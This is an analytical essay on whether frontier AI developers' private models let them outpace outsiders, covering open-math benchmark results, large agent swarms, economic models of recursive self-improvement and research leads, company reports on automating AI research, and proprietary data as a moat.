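The solutions that companies choose to announce don't show how often their models fail. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) avoided this by fixing the problems and the budget in advance. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, maintains a website of problems posed by the prolific mathematician Paul Erdős. From the 652 that were still open, he chose 68 that he thought especially interesting and difficult. A human solution to any of them would have merited a paper in a high-level journal.

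Each model got one attempt at each problem, with up to $300 of computing at public prices and 72 hours of working time. It had a library of 476,000 mathematics papers but no internet connection or human help. To succeed, it had to prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean. The test is severe because a model that finds a correct argument can still run out of money while formalising it. Other researchers used 1.2 million lines of code to formalise an 18-page proof by an earlier OpenAI model, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026).

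A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68, while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Astra initially had a larger budget than the other models because Epoch's software calculated its spending at Sol's prices, which turned out to be about half of Astra's own. As a result, Astra spent more than $500 on each failed attempt. Adamczewski and Bloom corrected for this by discarding a third Astra solution, which had cost $405.

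Astra solved problem 74, about colouring infinite networks, in all six of its attempts, and problem 126, about prime factors, in all four. The other models solved neither. Astra's repeated successes are unlikely to be luck, so its advantage on these two problems seems to have come from a better model, not more attempts.

Outsiders might still have solved these problems with the other models. Sol made only one attempt at problem 74. If it had a 20% chance of success on each attempt, it had an 80% chance of failing that one. Ten outsiders who each paid for one attempt would then have had an 89% chance of at least one success, for at most $3,000 in total. To rule this out, Epoch would have had to give the weaker models many more attempts. Astra was also exclusive only briefly, since OpenAI began releasing it within days of Epoch's announcement on 1 September.

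#### What more attempts added

Epoch then ran Astra with larger budgets and some changes to the agent's set-up. Over all attempts, Epoch spent more than $220,000, about 11 times the nominal cost of the benchmark run, and Astra solved five problems instead of two. In the formula for a single pool, this would correspond to a λ of about 0.4. That estimate is unreliable because it comes from five solutions and an unsystematic set of attempts, but it is the closest there is to a measurement on open problems.

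Astra succeeded in 14 of its 20 attempts at the five problems it solved. Epoch's 172 attempts at 56 other problems, two to five at each, all failed. If the 14 successes had fallen at random across all 192 attempts, we would expect them to be spread over about 13 problems rather than five. Astra evidently had a good chance on a few problems and little or none on most of the others, so repeated attempts helped less than they would have if every problem had been equally hard.

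Repeated solutions to the same problem also tended to be similar. Adamczewski and Bloom's first impression was that the 12 solutions to three problems contained seven distinct arguments: three in the six disproofs of problem 74, three in the four proofs of problem 126, and essentially one in the two disproofs of problem 1. Additional proofs of a theorem can teach mathematicians something, but they don't settle another question.

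Spreading the $220,000 over new problems might have produced 22 solutions instead of five, since at $300 an attempt and a success rate of 3%, a solution costs about $10,000. But good problems can be scarcer than agents. Epoch would have needed more than 700 new problems of the same kind, which is more than all the unsolved problems on Bloom's site.

Adding more agents to a single attempt may not help much either. Adamczewski and Bloom cite OEIS Open, a collection of 492 conjectures about number sequences, on which an agent that could delegate to other agents did no better than a simple one. They gave Astra the more elaborate version anyway, because future models might use it better.

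Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October, many of them in OpenAI's October release of more than 700 proofs. Because there was no fixed budget, the count doesn't show how much was due to a better model and how much to more attempts. But at least 12 of the problems that remained unsolved after Epoch spent $220,000 on them were solved soon afterward.

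### Ten thousand agents and two mathematicians

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize problems is to determine whether a smooth flow can develop a singularity, a point where the equations break down because a tiny part of the fluid starts to move infinitely fast. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's researchers heard a rumour that somebody had solved two of the seven problems, and they set a new internal model to work on the rest. The company described this model as "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). About 10,000 agents took part, and OpenAI's executives said the solution cost millions of dollars.

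By 6 September the agents had a proof, verified in Lean, that a singularity can form when a smooth external force acts on the fluid. OpenAI counted 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens from the agents working on this problem. The agents used another 170 billion tokens on the other problems they attempted. Willison calculated that all 300 billion tokens would have cost $15 million at Astra's public price, so the Navier–Stokes share would be $6.5 million. The actual cost of running the internal model may be quite different.

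Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, working on a closely related problem, showed that the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without internal friction, can also develop a singularity under a smooth external force. Many in the field saw this as a step towards Navier–Stokes, according to Scientific American. Quanta Magazine reported that the pair announced their result on the evening of 7 September, 12 hours before OpenAI's announcement.

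The apparent near-tie between two mathematicians and OpenAI's 10,000 agents is misleading, because OpenAI started only after it heard the rumour, which it later realised was about the pair's work. In less than a week, it reached the result that theirs had been a step towards. OpenAI also used far more resources. Few university groups could spend millions of dollars on one problem in six days, and a million outsiders with $20 each have no easy way to pool their money for a single attempt. A firm's ability to put so many agents on one problem at short notice may matter as much as the quality of its model.

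However, OpenAI's agents used an existing approach, known as forcing, which Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed. Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had learned of the pair's progress and adopted their method. OpenAI denies that its researchers or agents saw the pair's work beforehand. Even if OpenAI is right, the rumour of the pair's progress was useful because it suggested that problems of this kind had become solvable.

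The episode is therefore a poor test of whether outsiders can keep up. As an Anthropic employee, Alpöge may have had tools that most mathematicians don't. Agents that tell each other which approaches have failed should duplicate less work, which would raise λ. But OpenAI had no comparison group of 10,000 agents working separately, so the episode also doesn't show how much the 2.7 million messages contributed.

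### What outsiders have found with public models

People outside the AI companies had already solved open problems without a private model. In late 2025 the Swiss mathematician Johannes Schmitt reported that GPT-5 had solved one without human help, using techniques from a different part of algebraic geometry than a specialist would normally try. The result was still awaiting peer review when The Decoder covered it in *GPT-5 allegedly solves open math problem without human help*. Schmitt also used Gemini 3 Pro and Claude for the paper. Outsiders can combine rival companies' models in this way, whereas a developer's own staff mostly work with their employer's.

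In March 2026 Kevin Barreto and Liam Price used GPT-5.4 Pro to solve a problem about hypergraphs, which are networks whose links can join more than two points. It was the first confirmed solution in Epoch's collection of open research problems, according to AI Beat's *When an AI writes the math paper* (2026). The pair had developed their prompting method by working on Erdős problems, so their success came partly from skill they had gained using models that anyone could buy.

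Alpöge's counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, announced on 19 July, is a more famous result but a less clear case. The conjecture concerns when one polynomial formula can undo another. Adamczewski and Bloom record that he found the counterexample with Claude Fable 5. Any customer could use that model by then, so the discovery didn't require a private system, even though Alpöge works for the model's developer.

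Public models have also repeated at least one of the ten results that OpenAI announced in August. Both Sol and Fable proved in their ordinary chat interfaces that non-sofic groups exist, according to a post quoted by thezvi. These are infinite groups that finite permutations can't approximate, and nobody had known whether any existed. In thezvi's view, getting a result often just takes asking the right question and letting the model work on it.

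This is weaker evidence for outsiders than it looks, because they asked Sol and Fable only after OpenAI had revealed that an AI model could solve the problem. Without that information, someone choosing among a hundred open problems would have had to try many that no model could solve. OpenAI's estimate of $2,000 in tokens for all ten results also leaves out failed attempts. That is $200 a solution, compared with about $10,000 in Epoch's trial, which includes the cost of every failure. The problems and rules also differed, so the 50-fold difference doesn't measure how many failures OpenAI left out.

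Announcements therefore help the other side decide where to look. OpenAI's August results led outsiders to problems that public models could solve, and a rumour about two mathematicians led OpenAI to fluid equations. To keep this advantage, a firm would have to hide its discoveries as well as its model, and in mathematics it would then get no credit for them.

### Who knows what to work on?

In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that central planners can't run an economy well because much of the knowledge they need is scattered among millions of people. One of his examples was a shipper who makes a living by knowing which cargo ships have empty space. No statistical office would collect this information, and if one did, it would be out of date by the time it reached the planners. The same argument applies to research. A hospital pharmacist may know that two drugs interact badly in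 a certain kind of patient, and a farmer may know that a pump always fails in a certain kind of soil. Each can give a public model a problem that no AI company has thought of.

Eric von Hippel, an economist at MIT, found that users often solve such problems themselves. In a study published in 1976, he traced 111 improvements to four kinds of scientific instrument and found that users had invented, built and first tested about 80% of them. Manufacturers later turned the users' prototypes into products. He explained this partly by the effort it takes to pass on what users know. A chemist who needs a more sensitive detector understands the problem from daily use, and explaining all of it to an engineer can take longer than building the first version.

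In the formula, dispersed knowledge increases the number of distinct problems outsiders can work on, which made the difference between 1,000 and 31,600. Dispersed knowledge may also improve the quality of each agent. In a study of how people use Claude Code, Anthropic found that users who understood more about the subject got more good work out of the agent. A specialist with a weaker model might therefore do as well as a non-specialist with a stronger one.

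Even inside the AI companies, people supply most of the direction. Help Net Security reported that OpenAI's agents rarely did high-level planning between January and August. In interviews with OpenAI, staff mostly credited humans with the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, although one said an agent had suggested important ones. Adamczewski and Bloom note that their trial measures only whether a model can solve a problem, while in much of mathematics the harder part is finding the right question. As long as people supply most of the direction, a firm's 30,000 agents are limited by the questions its staff think to ask.

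Outside users' advantage in numbers is still partly potential, though. In an Anthropic survey of social scientists, 81% had used generative AI in their research, but most had not taken up coding agents. The median OpenAI researcher's agents cost $2,400 a day at public prices in October, or $600,000 over a year of 250 working days. The heaviest-using tenth of researchers each run up at least $23,000 a day. At those prices, even a professor who knows exactly what to ask may be able to afford only a few attempts.

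Scattered knowledge also protects outsiders least in mathematics. Anyone, including OpenAI, can read Bloom's list of Erdős problems, and most of the problems can be stated in a sentence or two. A problem in a factory or a clinic is harder to write down, and the person who has it may not realise that an AI model could help. We should therefore expect a private system to make a larger share of the discoveries in pure mathematics than in engineering or medicine, even if its technical advantage is the same in all three.

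A firm can also get some of the knowledge it lacks by hiring specialists, as Anthropic hired Alpöge, or by offering outsiders computing power in return for a share in the results. Hiring works best where a few experts know most of the important problems, and less well where every user knows a different one. A company can't employ every pharmacist, and an expert who leaves a hospital to join it soon stops seeing new cases.

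Partnership avoids this difficulty but requires trust, because the outsider has to describe the problem to a firm that could then use its thousands of agents to solve it alone. In the correspondence that Buckmaster published, his contact at OpenAI asked for details of his work so they could avoid competing, and offered computing power. Buckmaster asked to talk the following week. By the time they spoke, on 6 September, OpenAI had its own proof. Buckmaster also alleged that the OpenAI researcher Sébastien Bubeck had pressed him to drop Alpöge as a co-author because Alpöge worked at Anthropic. Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory", according to Hindustan Times.

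Whoever is right, other researchers may now hesitate before telling an AI company what they are working on. A firm could reassure them with a contract that gives them first claim to the result and forbids the firm's agents from working on the same problem. Without such terms, a mathematician with a promising idea may prefer to run a weaker open-weight model on her own computers, where no developer can see what she asks it.

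## Does a research lead feed on itself?

If research agents find a cheaper way to train an AI model, their developer can use it to build better agents, which may find the next improvement sooner. Proving a theorem does not improve the agents in this way. Whether this loop makes a private lead compound depends on how much AI research speeds up as AI improves, and on how much of the gain reaches the developer's rivals.

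The mathematician I. J. Good described this loop in 1965 and thought that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow once machines could design better machines. Most people now call the loop recursive self-improvement, but they use the term for anything from engineers coding with AI to a system that builds its successor alone. Cunningham and colleagues therefore avoid the term and ask about self-sustaining acceleration, meaning progress that would keep getting faster even if the number of researchers and the computing power for training stopped growing. Both are growing quickly today, so fast progress alone doesn't show that the loop sustains itself.

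### From one point of capability to the next

Their model has three links. A more capable AI adds to research effort, which combines human researchers, agents and the computing power for experiments. More research effort raises algorithmic efficiency, the capability a developer gets from a given amount of training compute. Higher efficiency then produces a more capable AI. The strength of each link is an elasticity, the percentage change in an output caused by a 1% change in an input. Acceleration sustains itself if

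return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to algorithmic efficiency > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues use estimates in which efficiency, staff numbers and computing power for experiments have all tripled each year, so the return is about 1. At that return, a lasting 1% increase in research effort eventually leaves efficiency 1% higher than it would otherwise have been. The increase doesn't permanently speed up efficiency growth, because each improvement makes the next one harder to find.

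The third term is about 6.5. Cunningham and colleagues estimated it by comparing models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) with the computing power used to train them. Tripling the training compute adds about 7 points, and they assume that tripling efficiency does the same. These figures roughly fit recent progress. Training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year, which should add 9 or 10 points on top of the 7 from efficiency. The total is slightly above the 15 points a year that the best models have gained.

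With these values, the middle term must exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means one extra ECI point must raise research productivity by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had raised its research productivity by 15%.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual figure has been about 9% per point. They start with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, when studies had found no clear evidence that AI helped engineers. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff reported in spring 2026 that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded.

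One extra point of capability raises research effort by 9%, which eventually raises efficiency by 9% and adds a little over half a point of capability. That half-point then adds about 0.3 of a point, and so on, for a total of about 2.3 points including the original. The loop therefore amplifies progress that comes from elsewhere, but each round adds less than the last. If each point raised research effort by 15% instead, it would produce another whole point, and the gains would continue without shrinking.

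### How much could the estimate be wrong?

The middle term is the weakest part of the calculation, and Cunningham and colleagues say they have almost no evidence for it. They think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. That figure also measures only how AI helps people's work, and research needs chips as well as labour. But the 9% figure is an average over more than a year, and they see ample evidence that the effect has been growing.

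The first term could be wrong too. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites central estimates of the return to research between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI research. The table changes one assumption at a time. Only the first row comes from Cunningham and colleagues; the others apply their formula to different numbers.

| Assumption | Gain in research effort per ECI point | Gain needed |
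|---|---|---|
| Original values | 9% | 15% |
| AI makes researchers twice as productive, not four times | 4% | 15% |
| Labour has only a third of the weight in research effort | 3% | 15% |
| The return to research is 1.9 | 9% | 8% |
| The whole fourfold gain came in the last 8 of the 16 points | 19% | 15% |

Reasonable changes can therefore put the loop well below the threshold or above it. In a note that METR published, two of the paper's authors called the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

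A second way to estimate the middle term uses a firm's spending instead of how productive people feel. If a firm spends its money sensibly, the importance of agents in its research should match the share of its research budget that goes to running them. An estimate from 2023 implies that one extra ECI point is worth about as much as 15% to 30% more agents. For one point to raise total research effort by 15%, agents would have to take up half of the budget if the 30% figure is right, and all of it if the 15% figure is right. No company publishes this share. Cunningham and colleagues think it is probably still low, but the hundredfold rise in OpenAI's use of computing power for internal coding suggests that it is rising fast.

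### What could slow the loop

Computer scientists have long known that when one part of a job speeds up, the remaining parts limit how fast the whole job can go, a principle called Amdahl's law. Suppose AI makes 80% of research work ten times as fast and leaves the other 20% unchanged. The whole job is then only about 3.6 times as fast, and even infinitely fast AI could not make it more than five times as fast. This has already happened at Anthropic, where human review of code became the constraint as Claude wrote more of it, The Next Web reported.

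Experiments may be a harder limit than code review, because they need chips. By one estimate, only a tenth of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into final training runs, with the rest going to experiments and other work that never directly reached a product. If agents propose ten times as many ideas but the firm has no more chips to test them, most ideas will have to wait. Better agents could partly make up for this by choosing experiments more carefully. Studies of how far research labour can replace experimental computing have been inconclusive. Chan and colleagues think the loop could not sustain itself if experiments had to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but they don't know whether experiments must grow that much. Researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small tests.

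If the agents discover methods that save the most computing power in very large training runs, the firm also can't get the full benefit until it has more chips.

METR researchers tested what happens when agents get more money to spend on a single research problem. The task was to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that enthusiasts compete to train as quickly as possible. From interviews with human contributors, the researchers estimated that each 1% improvement costs about $2,500 in human labour. The agents found their first improvements cheaply but had almost stopped finding more by the time the run had cost a few thousand dollars. This was a single run on one small task, so a different problem or a newer model might give a different result. Still, Cunningham and colleagues take the result as a sign that spending more on agents doesn't yet strengthen the loop much.

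AI may also improve only some parts of model training. Suppose training has two parts that use equal amounts of computing power, and agents make one of them ten times as efficient. Training as a whole then becomes 1.8 times as efficient, and further work on the same part can never make it more than twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of burst a growth spurt, which can look like self-sustaining acceleration until the easy part is finished.

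However good the agents are, each cycle of the loop also includes the time training runs take. Ord (2026) shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that capability can't grow towards infinity by a fixed date unless the length of a cycle, which he calls the generation time, falls towards zero. Growth can still be very fast without this. Developers may shorten the cycle by repeatedly improving a finished model instead of training a new one, but nobody knows how short it can get this way.

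If experiments limit progress, the leader slows down, but that doesn't necessarily help everyone else. Owning more chips then matters more, and having a better private model matters less. A different firm could take the lead and also be hard to catch.

### Narrow and broad abilities

The loop needs only capabilities that are useful in AI research. Cunningham and colleagues call these narrow capabilities, as distinct from the broad capabilities that make AI valuable in the rest of the economy. Narrow capabilities could accelerate while broad ones did not. For example, an AI system could become very good at making training cheaper without getting much better at running a business or planning a clinical trial.

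They think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term. It would probably also include software, games and much of mathematics, where the agent can quickly check by computer whether it has succeeded. In other fields, better algorithms might stop helping once data became scarce.

*Automating R&D is not sufficient for superintelligence*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, goes further. It argues that nobody can get good at solving problems without a supply of them, and that AI can find them only through slow and costly work in the real world. If so, a company that keeps its system inside a data centre would eventually run out of things to learn. The claim seems too strong for mathematics, where private systems have already solved famous problems. It is more plausible for medicine, where a new idea can take years to test on patients.

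But narrow progress could lead to broad progress. An agent trying only to improve a benchmark score might discover a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, which would help them in almost any field. Unless that happens, a self-reinforcing lead in AI research would let a firm prove many more theorems and write much better software, but not necessarily discover more drugs.

### If AI did all the research

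Cunningham and colleagues estimate how strong the loop is today, while *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models what happens once AI does much more of the research. In the model, progress in one area of research raises productivity in others. The economy adds a second loop, because higher output funds more research. Growth explodes if the two loops together overcome diminishing returns, and bottlenecks don't prevent this if automation advances fast enough. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI, growth becomes infinite within six years if AI does all software research and only 5% of the work in other areas. No real quantity can become infinite, so the model must break down before then.

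The two papers are compatible, and Halperin worked on both. A loop can be too weak to feed on itself while people do most of the research, but become strong enough when agents do most of it. Once agents do all the research, making them twice as efficient doubles the number a firm can run on the same chips, so research labour grows as fast as efficiency. The condition is then that the return to research exceeds 1.

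Chan and colleagues calculate that if the return stayed within their estimated range of 1.2 to 1.9 after full automation, and nothing else slowed progress, it would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half. They judge that productivity gains have not reached the threshold but are probably getting close to it. Chan's co-authors include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's Jack Clark, as well as academics with no product to sell. In their 2025 interviews, Field and colleagues found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at the leading AI companies.

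The economic loop also works inside a single company. A better model brings in more revenue, which pays for more chips, which help improve the next model. Cunningham and colleagues consider this effect already self-evident. A firm that keeps its best model private weakens this loop to strengthen the research loop.

### Acceleration is not divergence

Even a self-sustaining loop need not produce a single winner. Ord says recursive self-improvement makes winner-take-all more likely because it widens the capability gap between the leader and a rival a few months behind. A rival four months behind trails by less than one generation if each cycle of the loop takes six months, but by four generations if each cycle takes one month. The lag may shrink, though, if the rival's research speeds up too.

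Advances that spread between organisations can speed up all of them. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) models several organisations that learn from each other and finds that the whole field can be self-amplifying even when no single organisation is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each point of capability gained by one of two equal firms eventually leads to another 0.6 points for that firm and 0.5 for its rival. Neither firm's progress would be self-sustaining alone, because 0.6 is less than 1. But if both firms gain a point, each then gains another 1.1, so their joint progress accelerates. If only one firm gains a point, it then gains another 0.6 and its rival gains 0.5, so a lead of one point shrinks to 0.1. For the lead to grow, the firm's further gain would have to exceed its rival's by at least a full point.

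#### How large would the gap become?

The gap between a leader and a follower can settle, or it can grow without limit. As an illustration, let D be the gap in ECI points, and suppose that it changes each year by

g(u + bD) − kD

Here g is the base rate of progress, u is the leader's initial speed advantage, b is the extra speed from each point of lead, and k is the catch-up rate. Let g be 15 points a year, about the recent pace of the best models. The other values are invented. If u is 0.2, the leader starts out 20% faster, perhaps because it has more chips. If k is 0.5, the follower makes up half a point a year for every point it is behind, through distillation, published papers and the other routes.

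| Extra speed per point of lead (b) | Gap after 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.4 | 3.8 | 5.5 | 6 |
| 0.02 | 2.7 | 4.9 | 9.5 | 15 |
| 0.04 | 3.2 | 6.6 | 19.5 | No limit |

The firms start level in all three cases. If b is 0, the lead doesn't feed on itself, and the gap settles at 6 points, where the follower catches up as fast as the leader pulls away. If b is 0.02, each point of lead makes the leader 2% faster, and the gap settles at 15 points. The follower's lag is then eight months instead of four. The lead feeds on itself here, but too weakly for the gap to grow without limit. If b is 0.04, each point of lead adds 0.6 points a year to the gap while catching up removes only 0.5, so the gap never settles. The gap stops settling once b reaches k/g, or about 0.033.

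After one year, the three gaps are within a point of each other, too little to detect with ECI scores. A firm could therefore be on a runaway path for some time before outsiders could tell. They could also easily mistake temporary growth, such as a gap widening from 6 points to 15, for runaway growth.

Secrecy widens the gap more when a lead feeds on itself. Suppose that withholding a model lowers the catch-up rate from 0.5 to 0.4. If b is 0, the gap would settle at 7.5 points instead of 6. If b is 0.02, it would settle at 30 points instead of 15, and if the catch-up rate fell to 0.3, it would never settle.

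General acceleration can also hurt followers. If everyone's base rate doubles to 30 points a year and the catch-up rate doubles too, the gaps settle at the same levels as before. But if the catch-up rate stays at 0.5, the gap with b at 0.02 grows without limit. Followers need to get faster at copying as well as at research. Their own agents can help them rebuild a method they have read about, but they still have to wait for their training runs to finish.

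Cunningham and colleagues' 9% comes from a model with diminishing returns, in which extra research effort eventually raises the level of efficiency but doesn't permanently speed up improvement. The gap equation doesn't include diminishing returns, and its b is the lasting gain in speed from each point of lead, after allowing for harder problems and bottlenecks. Setting b to 0.09 would therefore be a mistake, and would imply that a large gap doubles about every ten months. Nobody has measured b. Estimating it would require comparing how fast several firms improve when their leads differ, which is difficult when their systems are private.

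### What the companies report

In *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Anthropic argued that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that the evidence has to come from inside the companies. Its main measure is now the Anthropic R&D Automation Index. The company used internal records, including Slack messages, to rate each kind of research and engineering work from AL0 (no AI involved) to AL5 (no human involved). Raj reported in *AI is now building AI* that Claude led 26% of the work in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. This level is AL4, where Claude does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was rated at least AL3, where the AI does large parts of a task under close direction. None was at AL5, which Mint explains would require Claude to find a problem, decide what to do about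 it, test a solution and put it into use without human help.

The index measures who does the work, not how fast research goes. If Claude's 26% had taken no time and nothing else had changed, the work as a whole would have gone only about a third faster. The actual gain could be larger, because AI also helps with the rest of the work. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI made its research significantly faster, but that it didn't yet believe AI had doubled its speed.

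METR published a more detailed assessment in November, after 11 weeks of studying confidential research, interviews and data on unreleased models. Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială începe să-și accelereze propria dezvoltare* reports METR's estimate that the abilities of Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI, though it called this figure uncertain.

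These findings are consistent with Anthropic's statement in August. If the earlier pace was 1, it rose to 1.9, and AI contributed about 0.7 of that increase. Without AI, the pace would have been about 1.2, so AI made progress roughly 1.6 times as fast, which is less than double. This assumes that AI contributed little before October 2025.

The assessment is the best evidence so far that the loop is real, but it isn't fully independent. Salvaggio (2026) points out in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that Anthropic commissioned the assessment and removed the evidence METR had found most useful, saying it could help competitors. Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public. METR found no conclusive evidence of a major obstacle to progress over the next year. It also found that AI working alone could not yet contribute very significantly to the main stages of model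 training.

A rise from 1 to 1.9 doesn't show that the acceleration will continue by itself, because a single large improvement in coding agents could have raised the pace to a new level, where it would then stay. Burtsev similarly argues that fast progress is neither necessary nor sufficient for self-amplification. In *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, Wen (2026) surveyed published experiments and found that some systems improve how they make later improvements, but only in limited settings. No experiment had established reliably accelerating self-improvement.

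OpenAI's figures now look less like evidence against the loop than they did in September, when the writer Ramez Naam read the trend in the company's real research tasks as flat. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026), OpenAI estimated in a November report that its agents succeeded in March on only 23% of tasks that take a person two to four hours and 13% of tasks that take four to eight hours. By October, both rates had at least doubled. OpenAI cautioned that part of the increase may come from changes in which tasks researchers give the agents. If researchers have learned to pick tasks that suit the agents, the success rates can rise without the agents improving.

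People supplied most of the main ideas behind the company's latest models, but agents may be starting to contribute. In the same report, a researcher who worked on the first stage of training GPT-6.2 Astra described an idea that worked well only after Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, suggested a change. Some researchers complained that agents lack "research taste" and produce poor work that needs close checking. Another had no confidence that people would stay ahead in generating ideas for long.

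Google seems to be running a similar loop. The blogger therandomarchivist, in *2027*, quotes Google co-founder Sergey Brin as saying in October that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI [recursive self-improvement] treadmill". Two weeks later, chief executive Sundar Pichai told investors that AI was already speeding up Google's training and releases. Both men had reason to sound optimistic, and neither gave a figure.

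If research is speeding up at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google alike, the feedback loop may widen their lead over outsiders without widening the gaps between them. A rival whose pace had also risen by a factor of 1.9, METR's figure for Anthropic, would be no further behind Anthropic in time than before. Nobody has published a comparable figure for OpenAI or Google, so we can't tell whether the gaps between the three are growing.

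## Does exclusive data make a lead last?

Rivals can't copy data they have never seen, even if they can rebuild a method they have read about. Korinek and Vipra count data, along with computing power and talent, among the key inputs to a leading AI model. Chesterman and Loy (2026), in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that privileged access to all three has moved the centre of AI research from universities to private laboratories. If some of a company's data were both useful and irreplaceable, its lead could last even after rivals matched its methods and chips.

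### Who holds which data?

AI research systems learn from at least five kinds of data, and the developer controls only some of them.

| Kind of data | Example | Who usually holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Public literature and databases | Papers, patents, gene sequences | Everyone |
| Records of use | A chemist's corrections to an agent's plan | The developer, if the user's terms allow it |
| Training tasks with automatic scoring | A programming problem with tests that grade the answer | The developer |
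| Laboratory measurements | The yield of a chemical reaction, including reactions that failed | The laboratory that ran the experiment |
| Customers' confidential records | Patient histories, factory logs | Hospitals, drug companies, manufacturers |

Scored tasks are valuable because a model can practise on them without a person marking its work. A developer can have its agents write thousands of new tasks, but a rival with capable agents can do the same.

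Records of failed experiments are much harder to get, because journals mostly publish successes. In 2016 a team led from Haverford College, in Pennsylvania, collected records of almost 4,000 reactions from old laboratory notebooks, including many unpublished failures. A model trained on these records chose conditions for making new crystals and succeeded 89% of the time, compared with 78% for experienced chemists. The team didn't compare it with a model trained only on successes, so the result doesn't show how much the failures helped. It does show that a few thousand records from one laboratory can be enough to beat experts on a narrow problem.

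Owning research data mostly means controlling who can see it. American copyright law doesn't protect facts, so a company that measures how a molecule behaves usually relies on secrecy and contracts to keep the results exclusive. Privacy law also limits what data hospitals can sell. But since 2007 American law has required the sponsors of many clinical trials to post summary results, whether or not the drug worked. The sponsors usually keep the detailed patient records.

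### Data can be in many places at once

Unlike a chip, a dataset can serve any number of firms at once. In 2020 the economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti built an economic model around this property. In their model, firms that own data hoard it because they fear a competitor would use it to replace them. This hurts society, because other firms could benefit from the same data at almost no extra cost. If consumers own the data instead, they sell it to many firms while holding some back for privacy, and the outcome is close to the best possible.

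The same reasoning helps predict when a hospital or laboratory would give one AI company exclusive access to its data. Suppose, in an invented example, that a hospital group could license its records to five AI companies. If each company would study a different disease and pay $10 million, the group could earn $50 million by licensing to all five, so it would refuse an exclusive deal for $20 million. But if all five would develop the same drug, competition might reduce the value of the records to $2 million for each company. Five ordinary licences would then bring in $10 million, half as much as the exclusive deal. We should therefore expect exclusive deals mainly where the buyers would develop competing versions of the same product.

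### More of the same

Additional data usually help less and less. In a standard statistical estimate, the error falls with the square root of the number of records, n:

error ∝ 1/√n

If 10,000 records leave an error of 1%, it takes 40,000 to reach 0.5% and 160,000 to reach 0.25%. A firm with four times as many records as its rival always has half the rival's error, but the gap shrinks from half a percentage point to a quarter of a point when both quadruple their records. Large language models follow a similar pattern. According to a formula DeepMind researchers estimated in 2022, doubling the training text removes only about 18% of the prediction error that comes from having too little text.

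Patrick Bajari, Victor Chernozhukov and colleagues tested this at Amazon in 2019, using the company's weekly sales forecasts. They separated the effect of having more products in a category from the effect of having more weeks of sales history for each product. In theory, both should reduce the error at the square-root rate. A longer history improved a product's forecasts, with diminishing returns, but adding products to the category made almost no difference, with a few exceptions. Forecasts also improved over the years even after they controlled for both kinds of data, which suggests that Amazon's methods were getting better.

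Retail forecasting is very different from scientific research, and Amazon's forecasting models were much simpler than today's AI systems. But the result is a reason not to judge a dataset by its number of records. A developer with a billion conversations about medicine may know less about how one rare cancer progresses than a clinic that has followed 500 patients for ten years.

### When learning from users protects a leader

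A developer that serves more people can learn more from them, improve its model, and attract still more people. In a 2023 paper, the economists Andrei Hagiu and Julian Wright found that this argument holds only under certain conditions. They distinguished across-user learning, in which one customer's data improve the product for everyone, from within-user learning, in which the product improves only for the customer who supplied the data, as when an assistant learns how one laboratory labels its samples. Whether either kind protects the leader depends on how quickly the learning levels off, how much each firm has already learned, and which firm customers expect to win.

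Suppose the leader's extra learning makes its product worth $5 a month more to each customer. A rival can win a million of those customers by charging $5 less. If the rival learns everything the leader knows within six months, the discount costs it at most $30 million, which a well-funded competitor can afford. But if the leader keeps learning as fast as the rival, the rival never catches up and has to offer the discount forever.

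Evidence from AI models suggests that usage data has not protected a technical lead for long. Eastwood's *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?* describes research by Frank Nagle and Daniel Yue on OpenRouter, a marketplace where customers can switch between models. From May to September 2025, closed models processed almost 80% of the text there, so their developers presumably had far more users to learn from. Yet open models usually matched a new closed model's benchmark performance within 13 weeks, down from 27 weeks a year earlier. Epoch AI measured a similar lag of 3.5 months in the same year.

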